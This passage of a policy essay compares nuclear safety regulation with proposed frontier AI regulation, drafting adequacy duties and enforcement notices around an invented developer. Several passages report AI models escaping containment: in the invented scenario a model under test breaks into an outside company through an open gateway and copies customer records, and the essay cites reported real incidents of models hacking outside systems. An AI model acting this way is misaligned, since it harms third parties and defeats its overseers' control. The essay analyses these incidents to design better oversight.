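The reviewers had a serious case. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995, and delay harms energy security and the climate. The government says safety cases have become too detailed and are written to satisfy regulators. It wants short, practical ones that licensees own and understand, rather than having licensees pay consultants "to tick boxes". This could improve safety, because people running a plant can't follow a safety case they don't understand. The government also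 wants companies to stop applying nuclear procedures to ordinary hazards, such as scaffolding, that have no bearing on nuclear safety.

The radiation guideline that ONR proposes to relax illustrates the argument over proportionality. Even the proposed, higher figure is less than 4% of the average person's yearly dose, and the government is not changing the legal dose limits. A company that spends heavily to get below the current figure may gain very little safety.

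Critics worry more about the overall direction of the changes than about any single one. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' blog post from 39 Essex Chambers, suggests that ONR may come to accept risks that would now stop a licence application, though safety cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy it. The post warns against losing caution altogether, given how bad a nuclear accident could be. It also describes ONR's response so far as cooperative and says that none of ONR's changes yet amounts to a "radical reset".

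### Telling reform from capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Much of the nuclear programme looks like legitimate reform rather than capture. The government published its reasons, ONR is consulting on the new principles, and the changes would apply to the whole industry instead of helping one company in a dispute. The legal dose limits would also stay in place, which supports the prime minister's claim that this was "not deregulation".

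Other parts of the government's response give more cause for concern:

- The government set up an independent expert panel to define how much radiation risk is acceptable, having already called ONR's figure "overly conservative". It said it would take additional action if the result did not achieve what the recommendation intended.
- It promised to improve pay for specialist staff at regulators, but made this depend on "substantial cultural change programmes". ONR needs those staff, so ministers gain a way to put pressure on it.
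- A new Nuclear Commission will settle issues on which regulators disagree. 39 Essex Chambers says it is unclear how much of ONR's licensing role the commission will take over.
- The response describes ONR's new role in two ways. One passage gives ONR the "ability to consider" growth, climate and national security, while another gives it an objective to "further the delivery" of the government's goals in those areas.

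Parliament's wording will decide whether ONR may consider growth or has to further it. ONR can still decide that safety comes first if it may only consider growth, but if it has to further growth, a licensee that dislikes an expensive specification could ask a court to find that ONR had neglected one of its statutory objectives.

None of this shows that ONR is captured. Much of the pressure comes from ministers, who want more reactors and whose government already owns several of the licensees, but the response also answers complaints from industry. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure, because governments want AI companies to invest and the armed forces want to use their models. A developer might find it easier to convince the finance ministry that the regulator is holding back growth than to convince the regulator that the developer's safeguards are adequate.

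A pattern of senior officials overruling inspectors in particular cases without a safety reason would be stronger evidence of capture. ONR's enforcement decision records could show whether such a pattern exists.

### Whether vague duties attract more lobbying

Companies may lobby hardest against vague duties, since they can't predict what a regulator will demand. The American record offers some support for this. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" disappeared, while duties to publish documents and report incidents survived. Hochul also cited a lack of specificity as a reason for the rewrite.

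But the same opponents also attacked precise duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and to identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. It said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Andreessen Horowitz called the computing threshold arbitrary and compared it to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would now cover a smartphone. In New York, negotiators fought over whether the reporting deadline should be 72 hours or 15 days, and they cut the maximum fines by 90%. UK ministers likewise singled out ONR's precise dose figure.

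Sorting the American provisions by what they would cost a developer explains more than sorting them by how vague they are:

| | Costly, or able to stop a release | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Open wording | "Reasonable care" and the bans on "unreasonable risk": gone | Updating a framework "as appropriate": kept |
| Precise wording | Shutdown capability and yearly audits: gone | Publishing a framework and reporting incidents by a deadline: kept |

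This is a small sample, and the two states are not independent cases because New York copied much of California's text. Still, vague wording survived where it burdened developers little or helped them, so they evidently accept some of it. For instance, New York's ban on misleading statements about safety exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

A vague legal duty probably affects where companies lobby more than how hard they lobby. To change a number in a statute, a company needs a majority of legislators, and the vote is public. If the statute says "adequate", the company can get much of what it wants by changing the guidance that explains the word, which usually attracts less attention. ONR can raise its dose figure fivefold without a vote in Parliament because the figure is guidance.

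New York's amended law creates a similar opening. It gives the new oversight office broad power to make rules and consider further reporting requirements, and charges large developers for the office's running costs. The companies therefore have good reason to stay in close contact with the office long after legislators have moved on to other issues.

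## Drafting a duty and a notice that can survive challenge

The invented company Larkfield AI illustrates how a legislator might draft an adequacy duty and how an inspector might enforce it. Larkfield trains frontier models and tests whether they can break into computers. The tests run on a closed network, and the law requires Larkfield to have "adequate arrangements" to keep the tests isolated from real systems. On 3 March a supplier leaves a gateway open. A model under test finds it, breaks into an outside company and copies customer records, and nobody notices for nine hours. The example is realistic, since Anthropic's own report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

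### What the statute should contain

The wording and time limits in this table are suggestions, based on what has held up or failed in the British, American and EU cases.

| Provision | Draft wording | Weakness it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | "A developer must make and implement adequate arrangements to keep cyber-security tests isolated from outside systems." | A fixed list of controls would miss new kinds of failure | The text alone doesn't tell a company what to do |
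| Factors | "Relevant factors include what the model can do, how the developer checks for outside connections, who watches the test and how quickly they can stop it." | Vagueness | Companies may neglect anything not on the list |
| Power to specify | "The regulator may require a developer in writing to take a particular step. The requirement lapses after 18 months unless renewed." | One company's doubt about what the duty means for it | The regulator needs to know what to ask for, and renewals take staff time |
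| Guidance | "A court must presume that a developer following the guidance complies, except for dangers it knew the guidance missed. Any other developer must show that its method works as well." | Disputes over whether guidance has legal force | Consultation makes the guidance slower to change |
| Notice and remedy | "A court may penalise a breach of the general duty only if the developer has failed to comply with a notice giving it at least 28 days." | Lack of fair notice | The first breach goes unpunished |
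| Expert appeal | "A judge and two technical members must decide an appeal within 60 days." | Judges without technical knowledge deciding what is adequate | Few experts have no ties to developers |
| Suspension | "An order stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it." | Appeals brought for delay | A company may have to obey an order that turns out to be wrong |

The general duty also needs a rule on proof. As with Britain's "reasonably practicable" duties, if a model under test reaches an outside system, the statute could require the developer to show that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent this. Larkfield knows how its network was set up, so putting the burden on it is fair enough in a civil case. In a criminal case, an American prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the crime.

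A list of factors makes an open-ended phrase easier to defend, as California found with its training-data law. If the word "include" introduces the list, the regulator can also rely on a factor that legislators didn't think of.

The presumption in favour of companies that follow the guidance gives them a good reason to do so. The exception matters because Larkfield might complete every listed check while knowing about a gateway that the checks don't cover. The regulator should also apply new guidance only to tests that start after a stated date. In the United States, an agency generally has to consult the public before making a binding rule, so guidance with this much legal force would probably take months to issue.

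### Letting the company put things right first

A developer that has had a chance to correct a fault can hardly complain that it didn't know what the law required. Improvement notices in Britain already give that chance. Under the *Energy Act 2013*, the deadline for correcting the fault can't fall before the time for appealing runs out. The inspector can extend the deadline, but not while an appeal is pending.

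The drawback is that a company can breach the duty once without penalty. Larkfield could save money by leaving its gateways unchecked until an inspector complained, and fixing them then would not recover the lost customer records. California's 2018 privacy law gave companies 30 days to fix a violation, but in 2020 voters approved a change that ended this automatic right from 2023.

The right to a cure period should therefore cover only the general duty. A developer that ignores a written specification or lies to the regulator already knows it is doing wrong. A developer also should not get a second cure period for the same fault within, say, two years.

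Once the deadline passes, the penalty should grow daily. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay to a major release cost a developer about $21 million, or $0.7 million a day. A penalty of $1 million a day would exceed the cost of that delay, while a single $1 million penalty would be far below it.

### Who hears the appeal and what happens meanwhile

An expert panel is easier to staff for Larkfield's case than for most AI disputes, because many people who have never worked for an AI developer can check whether a network is closed. Far fewer independent people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a panel for that kind of case might need experts who have left AI developers and sold their shares. In the United States, the panel could review orders, but a court and jury would probably have to decide any federal fine for inadequate care.

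British fire safety law has a way to narrow these disputes. If a company has broken the law but can't agree with ONR on how to fix it, the two can jointly ask a government minister to decide what measures are necessary, according to the notes in ONR's *Enforcement Notice* about Dungeness A power station. An AI statute could send that question to the expert panel instead, because a minister may be trying to attract the developer's investment.

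Whether an order should stay in force during an appeal depends on what it requires. An order to check gateways should stay in force throughout, because Larkfield would lose little by complying even if it later won the appeal. Cancelling a release could cost it far more, so the tribunal should have to rule within about two weeks on a request to suspend such an order.

A US bill would limit the damage from a mistaken order by making orders expire. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state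 the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. These are good protections against orders that last longer than needed, but officials might have to prepare much the same evidence every three months to keep an order in force.

### From finding to notice

An inspector who expects Larkfield to appeal could work in this order:

1. Require Larkfield to keep the exact model, network settings, transcripts and connection logs, and take a full copy. The inspector shouldn't rely on Larkfield's own selection. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed.
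2. Record what failed separately from any theory about why it failed.
3. Find a benchmark that Larkfield could have read before 3 March.
4. Show that each proposed step is feasible and would probably have helped, ideally by trying it on a copy of the network.
5. Send Larkfield a draft, ask it to correct the facts and keep its reply.
6. Give the draft to a colleague who doesn't know the case, and ask how they would tell whether Larkfield had complied. If they can't answer, rewrite it.
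7. Serve the notice, publish the reasons and return on the deadline to check.

### Two notices

An inspector in a hurry might serve this on 2 April:

> Larkfield AI is contravening section 1 because its arrangements for isolating cyber-security tests are not adequate. Larkfield must bring its arrangements to an adequate standard by 14 May.

An inspector who had followed the steps above could serve this instead:

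> Larkfield AI is contravening section 1. On 3 March a model under test reached another company's computer through an open gateway. Larkfield has closed that gateway but still has no check that would find another. It must take the three steps below by 14 May, and must not run cyber-security tests on any machine connected to an outside network until it has taken the first. First, nobody checked the machines for outside connections, contrary to the benchmark "Before each test, check every route to an outside network" in guidance published last June. Before each test, someone who did not build the network must check every route from each machine the model can use and record the results, and the test may start only if every route is closed. Second, nobody watched the connections during the test, contrary to the benchmark "Monitor connections throughout and be able to stop the test at once" in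 the same guidance. Larkfield must install an alarm that cuts the network within 60 seconds of any outside connection, and demonstrate it to an inspector. Third, nobody was responsible for the supplier's gateway, contrary to the guidance's benchmark "Name one person responsible for isolation." Larkfield must name an employee who must approve every test in writing, including tests run by suppliers. Larkfield may use another method if it demonstrates to an inspector by 14 May that the method prevents every outside connection. It may appeal within 21 days.

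The guidance is invented, but its first two demands are realistic. In a report on its own incidents, Anthropic said that measures such as carefully checking internet access before a test and monitoring the logs live could have helped. If there were no official guidance, an inspector could use that report to show that Larkfield should have foreseen the problem, though it would be weaker evidence of what the whole industry does.

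ONR's Dungeness notice also lists failures in one column and actions in the other. People had used a building for up to ten months without a working fire alarm, and nobody had put its alarm call points on the maintenance schedule. But most of the actions require a "committed and resourced plan" that ONR agrees is adequate. A cooperative company would know it had finished once ONR agreed, but a hostile one could object that ONR had still not said what it wanted.

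### Before a UK tribunal

Suppose Parliament copies the appeal rules for ONR's notices. The *Energy Act 2013* requires an inspector to name the provision and explain why the company is breaking it, but the inspector "may (but need not)" say how to remedy the breach. The first notice would therefore fail because saying that the arrangements "are not adequate" repeats the accusation without explaining it. The lack of remedial steps would not by itself make the notice fail.

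The courts have also asked for more than the statutory minimum. In *BT Fleet v McKenna* (2005), a worker had injured himself lifting a tyre onto a machine. The inspector's notice called for mechanical lifting aids or "any other equally effective means". HSE then accepted that it could not reasonably insist on lifting aids, and the tribunal rewrote the notice to allow training and supervision.

The High Court cancelled the notice. According to the trade magazine Building's summary of the judgment, a notice must let the company know what is wrong, why it is wrong and how the inspector wants it put right. An inspector doesn't have to specify a remedy, but a confusing remedy can make the whole notice invalid. The second Larkfield notice therefore sets out what an alternative method has to achieve.

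A tribunal might still uphold the first notice by amending it. The High Court, in *MWH UK Ltd v Wise (HM Inspector of Health & Safety)* (2014), treated *BT Fleet* as a decision on its own facts. MWH coordinated safety planning for work on a tunnel under the River Tyne, where workers had been exposed to asbestos. The inspector blamed the company's lack of competence and ordered training. The tribunal thought the real fault was the lack of a system for ensuring clients got proper advice, so it changed the reasons in the notice. The judge held that a tribunal in this position is "not only entitled but bound" to consider such changes.

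That rescue took a long time. The inspector served the notice in November 2011, and the tribunal decided the case 13 months later, after five days of evidence. When the judge dismissed MWH's further appeal in February 2014, the two sides still hadn't agreed on a list of steps. If an appeal automatically suspended Larkfield's notice and took as long, Larkfield could test several generations of models before it had to change anything.

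Tribunals don't always fix a vague notice. In a housing case described in Tanfield Chambers' *Needs Improvement*, the tribunal quashed a notice as "not nearly specific enough" because it didn't make clear which flats it covered. The hearing came almost two years after the notice.

Larkfield would have to challenge the second notice on its facts. Under *Chevron*, it could produce new evidence that it had a working check on 2 April. It could also argue that 60 seconds is too short for the alarm, and the tribunal could change that number without cancelling the rest of the notice. Larkfield would gain little by arguing that closing the gateway had ended the breach, because the notice concerns the missing check.

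### Before a US court

The first notice would very probably fail in an American court. It has the same defect as the order in *LabMD*. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Cease and Desist Order as Unenforceable* reports that the court said that order set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". If Larkfield installed an alarm that took five minutes to cut the network, the judge could not tell from the notice whether Larkfield had disobeyed it.

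According to Fenwick's *Takeaways from the 11th Circuit's Reversal of the FTC's Data Security Order*, the *LabMD* court also pointed to a federal rule that requires a court to describe the acts it orders in the injunction itself, without referring to another document. British law, by contrast, lets a notice refer to an approved code. An inspector who might end up in an American court should therefore write out each step in full, as the second notice does.

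The second notice also stays close to what happened on 3 March, rather than using one open gateway as a reason to supervise Larkfield's whole security programme. Isolating a test network has almost nothing to do with speech, so a First Amendment claim would be weak. Larkfield would do better to argue that the agency lacked authority over testing or had too little evidence for a particular step.

If the agency also wanted to fine Larkfield for the events of 3 March, it would have to show that the company had fair notice before that date. The June guidance would help to show this, but the notice of 2 April would not, because it came afterwards.

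### How enforcement goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders as vague as the statute | Two inspectors disagree about whether the company has complied | Test each draft on a colleague who doesn't know the case |
| Guidance treated as law | Notices cite a paragraph of guidance but no danger, and inspectors reject other methods without testing them | Make the inspector explain what the company's own method fails to prevent |
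| Specifications that harden into a rulebook | Inspectors copy one company's requirements to all the others, and developers do nothing that isn't on the list | Give each specification an expiry date and keep enforcing the general duty |
| Settlements that teach nobody | The regulator announces a payment, and the next company makes the same mistake | Publish the facts, the benchmark and the remedy with every settlement |
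| A thin evidential record | The file contains the inspector's conclusion but no logs, or its reasons date from after the appeal | Collect the evidence and record the reasons before serving the notice |

The remedies can conflict. More specific orders are easier to enforce, but a regulator that writes enough of them ends up with a rulebook. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover containment after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A containment clause would be useful, but if Congress added a clause after each new kind of incident, the law would prepare developers only for the kinds that had already happened.

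A regulator needs some courage to publish a settlement, because a company will often pay more to keep the details quiet. The regulator can leave out technical details that would help an attacker, but it should still state what the company failed to do.

### Proposals for assessing safety cases and licensing developers

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor to judge the "adequacy" of its safety frameworks, monitoring and safeguards at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The assessor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and the government would get a report within 30 days of the original assessment.

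Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. The weakness is that the section on assessment sets no penalty for inadequate safeguards, although a developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting facts. If the assessor told Larkfield to check its gateways, the company could meet the deadline by replying that it intended to do so.

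The government could penalise Larkfield under another section if the company had promised isolation in its own framework. It could not use the bill's emergency power, because the theft of some customer records falls far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains more broadly that under the bill "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

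The bill's definition of acceptable safety is also weak. It requires enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected catastrophic losses. Read literally, the test lets the developer refuse to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve those losses, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The British gross disproportion test would require the developer to buy the safeguard. A later version of the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and Congress has not passed it.

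New powers can also displace existing ones. The FRONTIER summary describes its emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a different draft, which Anthropic had circulated to legislators, for arguably making it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Another bill introduced after the Hugging Face incident would instead let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

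Other proposals would make developers present a safety case before they start training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval. It compares this with the approvals required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

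A safety case could make enforcement easier. If Larkfield had written that no test machine could reach the internet, the incident would prove the claim false, and nobody would have to argue about what "adequate" means. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore prefer to write that a connection was "unlikely", and the regulator would have to reject such wording before approving the case. In a safety case written before training, however, Larkfield could make firm claims about its network but only predict what the model will be able to do, because nobody can test the finished model yet.

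*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval of this kind would be lawful in the United States even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure would give developers enough legal safeguards. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on the details of the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system partly because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision and made the exhibitor prove that the film was lawful. If a court treated a model as speech, an agency would very likely have to meet short deadlines and bear the burden of justifying any refusal.

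*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that Britain require licences for training large models, running large data centres and building applications on licensed models. It would also prohibit "environmental breakout", which includes a model reaching external systems if the regulator considers this unsafe. An inspector could more easily prove that Larkfield had breached this ban than that its arrangements were inadequate. But the ban would partly depend on the regulator's opinion, and ControlAI doesn't say what notice a company would get or how it could appeal. Developers would also need a "robust safety case" before making or deploying a system, and that phrase would need as much explanation as "adequate".

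ControlAI would turn the AI Security Institute into the regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) agrees that Britain needs a regulator with enforcement powers, though it takes seriously the objections that strict rules could hold back growth and that the Trump administration might treat British regulation of American models as overreach. But it suggests that it might be better to keep the institute separate as a source of expertise. Separation would also help enforcement, because Larkfield would be more willing to discuss a failed test with an institute that can't punish it. The statute would have to say whether the institute could pass that information to the regulator.
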